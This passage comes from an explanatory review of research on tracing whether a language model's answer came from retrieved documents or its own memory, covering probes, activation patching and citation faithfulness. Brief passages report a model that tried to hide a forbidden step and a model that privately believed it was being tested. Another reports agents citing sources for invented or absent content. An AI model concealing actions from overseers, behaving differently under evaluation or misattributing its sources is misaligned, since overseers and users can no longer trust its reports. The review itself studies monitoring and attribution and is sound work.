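- *Source separation precision* is the share of segments that a method assigns to the right collection. Because the two kinds are equally common, guessing scores 0.5.

TracLLM was best on the first metric in seven of nine comparisons. Every method's rankings changed considerably after fine-tuning, with consistency between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. The combined score never exceeded 0.48. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell after fine-tuning, while those from TokenShapley, which uses hidden states, changed only slightly. This is the most useful finding because only the weights had changed, so it is an example in real models of the effect that the invented Berlin numbers illustrate.

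The four methods did worst at source separation. They produce scores rather than source labels, so the researchers added rules to convert one into the other. Roughly, the rules label a high-scoring segment as coming from the context and a low-scoring one as coming from the model's weights. All the results were close to 0.5, and the best was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama. On the two smaller models, no other cutoff gave better results, so a poor choice of cutoff doesn't explain the low scores.

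However, the design of the test explains much of it. The labels record which collection a segment came from, not what the model used. If the fine-tuned model reads a segment from its training texts in the prompt and takes the answer from there, the correct label is still "weights". A method that always identified the model's actual source would therefore be scored as wrong in such cases.

The choice of questions adds to the problem. The researchers measured source separation only on questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly closed-book and the original model did not. This confirms that the model learned the answer during fine-tuning, but it also means that the model needs none of the six segments. Removing any one of them should have little effect, as with the Berlin page, so even an accurate removal score would have little to measure. If all six scores are low, it is sensible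 to conclude that the weights were enough for all of them, but labelling all six "weights" scores exactly 0.5. The test does show that these scores can't identify which texts a model saw in training, but that is a different question from which source drove an answer.

Fine-tuning may also store facts differently from the much longer training that comes before it. Trinh and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with other fine-tuning methods and settings.

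Their interpretation of the consistency results depends on what an attribution score is meant to measure. They treat a changed ranking as a fault because they want a segment that helps the model answer correctly to keep its score, even if the model already knows the content. But if a model relies less on a page after learning its content, a score that measures the page's causal contribution should fall. A score that stayed high would be closer to corroborative attribution.

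## Can the source be read from the model's internal state?

If an assistant still answers "Berlin" after someone removes the capital-city page, you can't tell from the reply whether the model was using the page before. You might be able to tell from the calculation behind the reply, which anyone who runs a model on their own computers can record.

The open models in most of this research pass text through about 30 layers. Each token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers called *activations*, which every layer updates. The model uses the last layer's version of that list to pick the next token. Researchers have tried to trace how a model chooses between memory and documents, and to predict from the activations which one an answer came from.

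### How a model chooses between memory and a document

Suppose one prompt contains the Berlin page and another contains the same page edited to say "Bonn". In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on both, copies the activations at one layer from the Berlin run into the Bonn run, and lets the Bonn run finish. If the answer changes from "Bonn" to "Berlin", the copied activations carried the information that made the difference. *Causal mediation analysis* uses such interventions to measure how much of an effect passes through each part of a model.

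Mehrdad Farahani and Richard Johansson applied causal mediation analysis in 2024 to Atlas, an early retrieval model in which one part reads the documents and another writes the answer. When Atlas could use either the documents or its weights, it relied more on the documents. They also distinguished the step inside the model that determines whether a document is relevant from the step that prepares its content for copying. Current chat models don't have this two-part design, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

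Much of the work on newer models has focused on attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Some heads mostly carry recalled facts and others mostly carry information from the prompt, though the division isn't strict. Brink and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which the two kinds of knowledge travelled through largely separate sets of heads, and both were still present later in the model's processing because neither shut the other off. If that also holds when the sources agree, memory and the document may often both push the model towards "Berlin".

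Julian Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single control over whether a model follows a document or answers from memory. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same question and the same false document, but with instructions to follow the document in one and to use memory in the other. Patching activations between the two showed which layers carried the instruction. They then found one *direction* in the activations that controlled the choice. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and the weighted sum of those numbers is a single score. Shifting that score switches the model between following the document and answering from memory.

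What sets the control in ordinary use is a separate question, and part of the answer comes from testing models from outside. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put 450 factual questions to five large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, along with a one-sentence false answer to each. The results depended heavily on how the conflict arose:

- When the models saw only the false sentence and the question, they almost always followed the sentence. Claude did so 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent.
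- When the models had first answered closed-book and then read that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. All five models held on to their answers more often for popular subjects. Llama 4 Maverick gave way on 84.6 percent of the most obscure facts but only 53.8 percent of the best-known ones.
- When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they followed it nearly every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they followed the document between 6 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model.

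Jeripity Venkata describes the second situation as a contest between a document and active memory. But the model's first answer was by then in the prompt, so it was also contextual knowledge. The words "new source disagrees" may also have made the models more cautious. Memory still seems to have played a part, because popularity strongly affected how much the models defended their earlier answers, even though every prompt contained one.

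These results show that the same model, with the same fact and the same false sentence, can follow either source depending on the framing. A signal that researchers find in the model's activations under one framing may therefore not work under another.

### Predicting a choice, changing it and normally making it

A direction in a model's activations can mislead researchers in two ways. It might predict which source the model will follow without affecting the choice. It might also change the choice when researchers push on it but play no part when they don't, just as an emergency brake can stop a train but isn't used for normal stops.

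In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested these possibilities separately. In their prompts, they stated something false, such as that grass is purple, and then asked for the colour. In the low-authority version they called the claim an unverified rumour, and in the high-authority version they said the grass was "definitely" purple. Switching from low to high authority raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 14 to 90 percent in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

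To find a direction for authority, they used prompts in which the statement was true, so that memory and context agreed. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority prompts. They then tried the direction on prompts with false statements:

| Question | Test | Result in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the direction predict the choice? | Score ordinary runs along it | The scores separated answers that followed the prompt from answers that followed memory |
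| Can it change the choice? | Add four times the direction to low-authority runs | Answers that followed the prompt rose from 14 to 76 percent |
| Does the model normally use it? | Swap the natural scores between matched prompts | Each swap closed about a third of the gap on average |

The swap is the most informative of these tests because it uses only values that occur naturally. For two prompts that differ only in authority, let *h* be the hidden state of the low-authority run, *s* the direction scaled to length 1, and *z*<sub>low</sub> and *z*<sub>high</sub> the two runs' scores. The edited state is:

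*h*′ = *h* + (*z*<sub>high</sub> − *z*<sub>low</sub>)*s*

This edit replaces the low-authority run's score with the high-authority run's and leaves the rest of its hidden state unchanged. The researchers repeated the edit at eight layers, then made the reverse edit to the high-authority run.

They report that the swaps closed 68 percent of the gap in Qwen, 56 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 30 percent in OLMo 2 7B. These figures add the effects of the two opposite swaps, so a complete reversal would score 200 percent. The average swap closed 34, 28 and 15 percent of the gap, respectively. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the choice in Qwen, but the direction leaves most of the effect of authority unexplained.

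The evidence is weaker for Llama and OLMo than for Qwen. Swapping along random directions did almost nothing in any of the three models. A stricter comparison used random directions that matched the way each model's activations naturally vary. In Qwen, the authority direction had seven times the effect of the strongest of these. In Llama it had only 1.2 times the effect, and in OLMo the difference was marginal.

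A direction learned on one subject also worked poorly on another. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57 percent of the gap in Qwen, while one learned from colours closed 9 percent. In a test on facts about US states and countries, a direction learned from one set separated high from low authority almost perfectly in the other, but swapping along it barely changed the answers. This test shows that a nearly perfect predictor can have very little influence at any one layer. However, the researchers swapped at only one layer at a time, which also had smaller effects in the colour test, so swapping at several layers might have changed the answers more.

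Authority is also only one influence on which source a model follows. A direction that tracks how confidently a claim is worded in a document could help explain why a model followed that document, without showing whether a particular answer came from it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why this work needs controls. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. The paper warns that methods for reading neural networks, including probes and causal tests, can produce findings from untrained networks with random weights that are as plausible as those from trained networks.

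Shih and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. Swapping along two directions instead of one roughly doubled the effect on new questions. When they shuffled the high- and low-authority labels and searched for directions again, however, they did at least as well in all 99 attempts. The second direction affected the answers, but there was no reason to connect it with authority.

### Probes trained on conflicts

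A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a language model's activations, without changing the model. To train a probe for the source of an answer, they record activations from many answers, label each answer "context" or "memory", and fit the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. The labels are hard to get because nobody can see the source directly.

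Zineddine Tighidet and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, got the labels for their probe from knowledge conflicts. They took facts a model had learned in training, put a statement contradicting each one in a prompt, and asked the model about that fact. They labelled an answer contextual if it repeated the false statement and parametric if it matched what the model had learned, and they ignored all other answers. The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply.

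The labels are sensible for these examples, but a probe can learn to predict them from something other than the source. Suppose the prompt contains "The capital of Germany is Bonn" and the model answers "Berlin". The answer comes from the model's memory, but it also contradicts the prompt. Since this is true of every parametric example in the training set, the probe may learn to detect the contradiction. If the model answers "Berlin" when the prompt contains no document, there is nothing to contradict, so the probe might mislabel the answer. Similarly, in every contextual example the document overrode a stored fact, while real retrieval systems often supply facts that the model never learned.

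### AttriWiki, a training set without conflicts

Brink and colleagues built their training set, AttriWiki, so that the model would have only one source available for each answer. They started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and used a fourth model, GPT-4o mini, to edit the text:

1. GPT-4o mini picks up to three names from a passage, such as people or places, leaving out numbers and dates.
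2. The researchers test whether the target model can produce each name without being given it. They use an invented dialogue, a direct question and a passage that stops just before the name. One success is enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
4. If the model doesn't know the name, it stays in the passage, so the model has to read it. GPT-4o mini removes a different name, so that missing names don't give away the label.
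5. GPT-4o mini adds an unfinished sentence, such as "The king is called", and the target model completes it.

Counting a name as known after a single success is deliberately strict. It discards some usable examples but makes it less likely that the contextual set contains answers the model had memorized. The process produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples per model.

The researchers recorded activations at two points, the first token of the reply and the last token of the name. Their main probe first blends the layers into one list of numbers:

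*h̄* = *α*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *α*<sub>*L*</sub>*h*<sub>*L*</sub>

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>*L*</sub> are the hidden states at the *L* layers, and the weights *α* are positive and add up to 1. The probe then calculates the probability that the answer came from memory:

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h̄* + *b*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Training sets the layer weights, the direction *w* and the constant *b*. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. If *w* · *h̄* + *b* is 0, the probe gives memory a probability of 0.5, and if it is 2, the probability is 0.88. This is ordinary logistic regression with an extra step for weighting the layers. At the first token of the reply, the probe put most weight on the middle and upper-middle layers.

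The probes' scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the two labels. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the probe finds. On held-out articles, the main probe scored between 0.91 and 0.92 at the first token and between 0.94 and 0.96 at the last token of the name. A larger probe with an extra nonlinear layer scored about 0.01 higher. A probe given only the final layer did clearly worse, scoring 0.84 at the first token.

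These scores are high, but the two kinds of passage also differ in wording. Names familiar to models tend to come from different articles than unfamiliar ones. Classifiers given only the passage's text scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from the topic, though clearly not all of it.

The text-only test leaves out a more obvious clue, which is that the answer appears in the passage in every contextual example and in no parametric one. A program that searched the prompt for the answer would score almost perfectly on AttriWiki. Activations could easily show whether the model is repeating a word from the prompt, and a probe could learn to detect that. Repeating a word often means the model used the passage, but it can also be a coincidence.

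Brink and colleagues tested whether the probes only detected repetition by using a decoy, a passage that contains the correct answer in an unrelated context. If the answer is Berlin, the decoy could be a page about the city's night life. A probe that only detected repetition would classify the answer as contextual. On Llama, the main probe's accuracy fell to 0.724 and the larger probe's fell to 0.541, about chance. The larger probe had evidently relied mostly on repetition, while the simpler main probe had learned more than that.

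Judged by the intended labels, even the simpler probe was wrong on more than a quarter of the decoys. Some of those labels may be incorrect, because the researchers didn't check that every decoy was irrelevant. An unrelated mention of "Berlin" can make a model more likely to say "Berlin", as with the night-life page that tipped the model towards its answer.

### How well does the probe work elsewhere?

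The researchers then tested the main probe, without retraining it, on two established question sets. SQuAD supplies a paragraph that contains the answer, and they kept only questions that the model couldn't answer without it. WebQuestions supplies no paragraph, so the model has to answer from memory. The probe's accuracy ranged from 0.92 to over 0.99 across the three models.

The probe probably does more than detect whether the prompt contains a paragraph, although that would have been enough to label every answer correctly in these tests. In another test, the researchers paired questions the model could answer from memory with random paragraphs, and the probe still labelled 92 percent of the answers as coming from memory.

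They also tested the probe on conflicts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, which were not in its training data. It scored between 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the best single-layer version of the earlier probe. These scores are well below those on AttriWiki and vary by subject. On Qwen, the earlier probe did better on questions about companies and their products, 0.76 to 0.63, probably because AttriWiki contains almost no facts about who owns which product. A company that wants to use such a probe would first have to test it on its own documents.

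Brink and colleagues then tested whether answers drawn from the wrong source were wrong more often. When the model knew the answer and was given a random paragraph, it needed to use memory. Answers that the probe traced to the paragraph instead had error rates up to about 70 percent higher. When the model didn't know the answer and was given the right paragraph, it needed to use the paragraph, and answers that the probe traced to memory had error rates only about 30 percent higher. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 20 percent would rise to up to about 34 percent in the first case and about 26 percent in the second.

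The smaller increase, 30 percent, is surprising because a model that doesn't know an answer and ignores the paragraph should be wrong nearly every time. Unless most answers were wrong anyway, such a small increase suggests that some answers labelled "memory" came from the paragraph, or that the models knew more than the closed-book test showed. The comparison also can't show that using the wrong source caused the errors, because a confusing question could cause both a poor answer and unusual activations. The probe's label is still a useful warning, particularly when the retrieved text may be irrelevant.

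### What does the label mean when both sources would do?

Brink and colleagues also ran the probe on overdetermined answers, which AttriWiki leaves out, and it labelled 87.1 percent of them as contextual. They take this to mean that models overwhelmingly prefer the context when both sources are available.

The figure rules out the explanation that the probe only detects whether the model has stored a fact, because such a probe would have labelled these answers as parametric. But it doesn't show that the other interpretation is right. The probe learned from cases with one available source, while these cases have two. It could be detecting that a relevant passage contains the answer, whether or not the model used the passage. Nobody has true labels for these answers, so the probe's accuracy on them can't be measured.

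The replacement experiment by Abbas and colleagues offers a rough comparison. When Qwen2.5-7B could also answer closed-book, it followed the edited passages 86.8 percent of the time, very close to the probe's figure. The match is mildly encouraging, but the two experiments used different questions. A better test would run both methods on the same answers and check whether they classify them the same way. Agreement would show only that the probe predicts how the model responds to an edited passage.

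The probe also gives only one probability, so a value near 0.5 could mean that both sources contributed or that the probe failed to identify the source. Brink and colleagues didn't change the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the answers changed. Their results therefore show that activations predict the source when only one was available, but not whether the model uses the signal that the probe detects.

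### Giving each source its own score

*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) argues that a single direction can't separate the two sources when both contribute. Suppose the context contributes *c* and memory contributes *m*. A single direction gives one score, *a* × *c* + *b* × *m*, where *a* and *b* are fixed. If the score is *c* − *m*, for example, a score of 3 could mean a context contribution of 5 and a memory contribution of 2, or 3 and 0. Infinitely many pairs give the same score, so you can't tell which pair produced it, however much data you collect.

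Their solution uses two perpendicular directions, one for each source (the "rank-2 subspace" of the title). To find them, they give the model the same question and document with three instructions: use only the document, only memory, or both. They copy activations from the single-source runs into the run that allows both, and find the layers where this changes the answer. They then learn one direction that moves the answer towards the document's version and another that moves it towards memory's.

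They can then score every token in a reply by measuring its hidden state along the context direction (*c*) and the memory direction (*m*). Ignoring minus signs, the context share is *c*/(*c* + *m*) and the memory share is *m*/(*c* + *m*), so a token that measures 6 for context and 4 for memory is scored as 60 percent context and 40 percent memory. Scoring a whole explanation can show how the balance changes as the model writes.

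The researchers tried this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Answers relied more on context in two datasets with many conflicts, and more on memory in two that depend more on common sense. In human-annotated replies from Llama, the memory share exceeded the context share by much more when the reply contained unsupported statements. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the memory share on three of the four datasets.

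The method can credit more than one source, which suits overdetermined answers better than a forced choice. However, converting the scores to shares makes two strong contributions look the same as two weak ones, since scores of 6 and 4 give the same shares as 0.6 and 0.4. The directions also come from prompts that *tell* the model which source to use, so they might partly represent that instruction, which is often absent in normal use. In the method's favour, learning the directions from a different dataset gave nearly the same ones.

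The results also conflict with the probe's in the case that matters most here, when memory and context support the same answer. Islam and colleagues conclude that models then lean towards memory, while Brink and colleagues conclude that they lean heavily towards context. Both teams studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Their questions differed, and Islam and colleagues rely largely on comparing datasets with different mixtures of agreement and conflict, so both could be right about their own material. But if they disagreed about the source of a single answer, such as "Berlin", there would be no true label to settle it.

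### From small open models to the largest ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading systems. The techniques could work on larger models. Brink and colleagues spent 2.33 dollars on GPT-4o mini and up to ten hours on one graphics processor to extend AttriWiki to a new model. The finished probe takes little extra computation because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. But each model needs its own probe, an update may require a new one, and only people with access to the activations can build it, which for the leading closed models means the companies that own them.

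The problem could also be harder with larger models. The small models recalled roughly half of the Wikipedia names in AttriWiki. A much larger model would presumably recall far more, leaving fewer facts that it could only have read in the passage. Builders of a training set could use private or invented facts instead, but the probe might then learn to recognize unfamiliar material. In ordinary use, a larger model would also more often have memorized an answer that the passage supplies too, and the probe's label is hardest to interpret in those cases. The probe was also built for short factual answers that contain a clear name, while assistants often write several paragraphs.

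Companies do read the activations of their largest models, mostly for other purposes. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey described how Anthropic's team had moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work with nearer-term benefits. One reason for the shift is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its output may reveal less about how it reached an answer. Another reason is that the company has to investigate incidents of unwanted behaviour, which often requires finding what in the context drove a model's decision. This is similar to finding which source drove an answer, although the investigators want to explain an action, such as an attempt to hide a forbidden step, more than to trace a fact.

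Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. A copy of the model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Anthropic used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model appeared to believe, but didn't say, that it was being tested.

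A tool like this might one day produce a description such as "recalling a well-known capital" while a model answers "Berlin" with the page in its context. That would be a useful lead, but the tool's training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions of the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, including changes to the prompt. Checking a claim about an answer's source in this way would mean returning to the removal and replacement tests, which give the least clear results when the model can answer correctly without the page.

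## Do a model's citations show what it used?

Most people who use an assistant can't rerun its prompt with a page removed, let alone read its activations. They can see its citations, but how much these reveal about which sources the model used depends partly on when the system added them.

### Citations added afterwards and citations written with the answer

Wallat and colleagues describe three common designs:

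- The model answers closed-book, and the system then searches for pages that back up the answer.
- The model reads retrieved pages and writes an answer without citations. A second search, independent of the first, then finds pages to cite.
- The model reads retrieved pages and writes the citations itself as part of its answer.

They consider any citation from a later search unfaithful by design. If the model answered "Berlin" from memory, a page the system found afterwards can't have influenced the answer. If the model read some pages first, the later search still uses only the finished answer and has no information about which page the model relied on. The search may find that page by luck, and the citation would then meet all three conditions for faithfulness. But it would have found the same page if the model had given the same answer from memory, so the citation isn't evidence of whether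 the model used the page.

Citations that the model writes itself can be faithful, but nothing guarantees that they are. A model produces text in order, and the citation usually follows the statement. By the time the model picks a source to cite, it has already written "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and it can look for a document that matches that statement.

### Do the cited pages support the claims?

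A citation that doesn't support its sentence is unfaithful whatever caused the model to write the sentence, and support is much easier to test than causation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether citations supported the answers given by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The researchers used conversations donated by 613 people, and also sent 1,000 prompts of their own to the four companies' models. They split the answers into single claims, downloaded the pages, and had a language model judge whether any page supported each claim. Human annotators agreed with 93 percent of the judgements in a sample.

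Between 30 and 46 percent of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Others were supported by a different citation in the same answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53 percent were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. About 15 to 20 percent of claims, or possibly more, weren't supported by any of the pages.

These figures measure whether a page supports a claim, so a claim that matches an uncited page may still have come from the model's memory. Unsupported claims are the most likely to have come from memory, though the model could have misread a page, or the page could have changed before the researchers downloaded it. Unsupported claims were also less accurate, averaging 2.84 for factuality on a five-point scale in ChatGPT's answers, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

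Only 1 to 2 percent of citations were invented links. Up to about 5 percent of cited pages did not appear in the search results, and Amani and colleagues attribute these to the model's memory. Unless such a page reached the prompt some other way, the citation can't be faithful, because the model didn't read the page while answering.

An earlier audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, focused on news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) in 31 percent of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76 percent of its answers, which the EBU (2025) attributed largely to poor sourcing.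 The study counted whole answers, while Amani and colleagues counted claims, so comparing the two audits can't show whether assistants have improved.

In research assistants that divide work among several agents, a bad citation can also pass from one agent to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through one such system. In one case, an agent invented a procedure for a Google cloud service, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation, and cited that documentation as its source. The system then restated the procedure in vaguer language and kept the citation. In another case, an agent reported figures about pension funds that appeared in several of its documents, but cited only an OECD report that didn't contain them.

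### Planting a few words in another passage

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a cited statement, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage.
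3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The alteration adds words to the passage but no facts, so if the answer stays the same, a faithful citation should too. A model that cites the altered passage is probably matching words, as we would expect if it chose its answer first and then looked for something to cite.

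| Passage that received the copied words | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is probably common. However, the original statement reappeared in only 63 to 70 percent of the new answers, and the rates exclude the other answers. The 12 percent, for example, is 116 of the 936 cases in which the statement reappeared. The researchers also didn't test how often the model would have cited each passage without the copied words.

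That comparison is important because citations can change for no visible reason. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer each prompt twice. In 15 percent of cases, the model cited a page in one answer but not in the other.

### The same experiment with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the missing comparison. They used the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters. They then calculated how much of the effect came from those words:

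attributable rate = *P*(model cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(model cites the passage | words not planted)

In one of their examples, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

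They ran this on four sets of questions. The first three in the table use passages from Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages:

| Question set | Attributable rate, relevant but uncited passage | Attributable rate, random passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371 claims) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

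For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four planted words restores the original prompt. The researchers had the model always choose its most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer, and they had picked the passage because that answer didn't cite it for the claim. For random passages, they had to measure the control rate because they had also swapped in a passage from another question. Without the planted words, the models cited that passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

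The control made a big difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time. Without the planted words, the figure was 100 percent, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited. The high rate after planting therefore came from the selection and isn't evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the attributable rates were 10.6 to 19.7 percent. Only the lowest rate, from RAGTruth, was based on enough questions to be reliable.

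### Why 57 percent and 14 percent don't conflict

Both studies used Natural Questions and planted words in relevant but uncited passages, but their results were 57 percent and 14 percent. The control can't explain the gap, because it subtracted nothing in Khan and Bhuyan's version. The studies also differ in several other ways.

The two studies used different models, one about fifteen times the size of the other. They also counted differently, since Wallat and colleagues left out answers in which the statement didn't reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If none of the omitted answers cited the altered passage for the statement, including them would lower the 57 percent to between 36 and 40 percent, which is still far above 14 percent.

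The citation format probably matters as well. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original citation, while Qwen had to choose between them. The two teams also chose different words to copy and retrieved their passages differently.

Qwen's 14 percent rate also varies by dataset, since the same model with the same prompt scored 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. Anyone who wants the rate for a particular system has to measure it on that system's documents.

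### Does rewarding correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes citations more faithful. In this common kind of training, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Three open search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, were trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan gave all of them the same passages and compared their attributable rates with Qwen's.

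They detected no improvement. The differences ranged from 1.6 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The only statistically significant one was for R-Search on RAGTruth, where planted words attracted its citations 3.0 points *more* often.

The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 7 percentage points. That is half of Qwen's rate on Natural Questions, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement from 14 to 10 percent. The agents had also been trained to run their own searches, which the experiment didn't let them do. Still, there was little reason to expect a large gain, because the agents' reward doesn't depend on whether they cite the passage they used for a sentence.

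### What attracts a citation

The planting experiment shows what attracts a citation, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Qwen might have read about Heath Ledger in the Ledger article both times, or recalled him from memory both times. If it then chose its citation by matching words, the citation would move to the cartoon in either case. So the 14 percent isn't the share of answers that came from memory. We also can't assume that the other 86 percent of citations were faithful, since a model can answer from memory and cite the Ledger article because it is the best match.

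Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for the moved citations. The planted words are in the cartoon passage, and the prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, so a model that cites the cartoon might be following that instruction rather literally. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

The replacement experiment by Abbas and colleagues comes closer to testing where an answer came from. Most models added citations to remembered answers about as often as to answers from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 100 percent of remembered answers and 96 percent of answers from the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no evidence of an answer's source.

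van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for what triggers a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short prompts with one document, a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and the beginning of an answer. Each question appeared once with a relevant document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. The researchers chose cases where the model was about to open a citation after the relevant document and end the sentence after the irrelevant one.

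They then used activation patching between the two runs. For each run they took the model's raw score for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and subtracted its score for a full stop. Calling this difference *D*, they calculated the effect of copying activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one:

effect = (*D*<sub>patched</sub> − *D*<sub>irrelevant</sub>) / (*D*<sub>relevant</sub> − *D*<sub>irrelevant</sub>)

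A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

The decision to cite began with matching names. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried the result forward to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Many components in later layers then contributed to the decision. Disrupting a single attention head could remove over 60 percent of the preference for citing, while restoring a single head typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent. This suggests that several conditions must hold before the model cites.

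The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", weren't among the strongest influences on the citation. One might expect them to matter most if citations depended on how the model had found its answer. Van Dort and Heuss take this as a sign that a shortcut running alongside the process of answering may determine whether the model cites a source.

The evidence suggests a shortcut, but the study's design limits it. Only the relevant document named Uganda, so matching names was enough to tell it from the irrelevant one. A harder test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't check whether answering and citing share components. And they studied one small model, mostly with a single one-sentence document.

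The researchers did test whether the components they found could change citations. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90 percent of missing citations. Multiplying the outputs of a stricter selection by 0.6 removed unwarranted citations in 9 of 13 cases, a very small sample. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. The components clearly affect how readily the model cites, but adjusting them did little to help it choose the right documents. Amplification also slightly increased unwarranted citations when the document was irrelevant.

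Matching names would fit the planting results. A relevant passage usually already mentions the people or things in the question, so adding a few words from the answer makes it an even better match. A random passage lacks those names, and words planted there attracted fewer citations in both studies. But nobody has shown that Command R+ or Qwen uses the same mechanism as Llama.

A page's layout can also affect how often a model cites it. Selvam and Ghosh found pairs of pages that supported the same fact, then rewrote one page in two ways, as continuous prose and with headings and lists, keeping its facts and the rest of the prompt the same. GPT-5.4 cited the structured version an average of 0.50 more times per answer. It was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to cite that version at least once, but this result was inconclusive, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to 10.4.

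A page's position in the search results affected citation less than the raw citation rates suggest, because search engines put better pages first. GPT-5.4 cited pages at the top of the results 85 percent of the time and pages in fifth place 43 percent of the time. But when the researchers swapped a page with its competitor, being higher added only 7.9 points, and in a second test it added nothing. These results concern which page the model cited, and it may have relied on either page, both or neither.

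### Training models to cite what they used

If rewards for correct answers don't improve citations, developers can reward the citations themselves, though what the model learns depends on what the reward measures. Developers have rewarded citations since at least 2022, according to the short history in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026).

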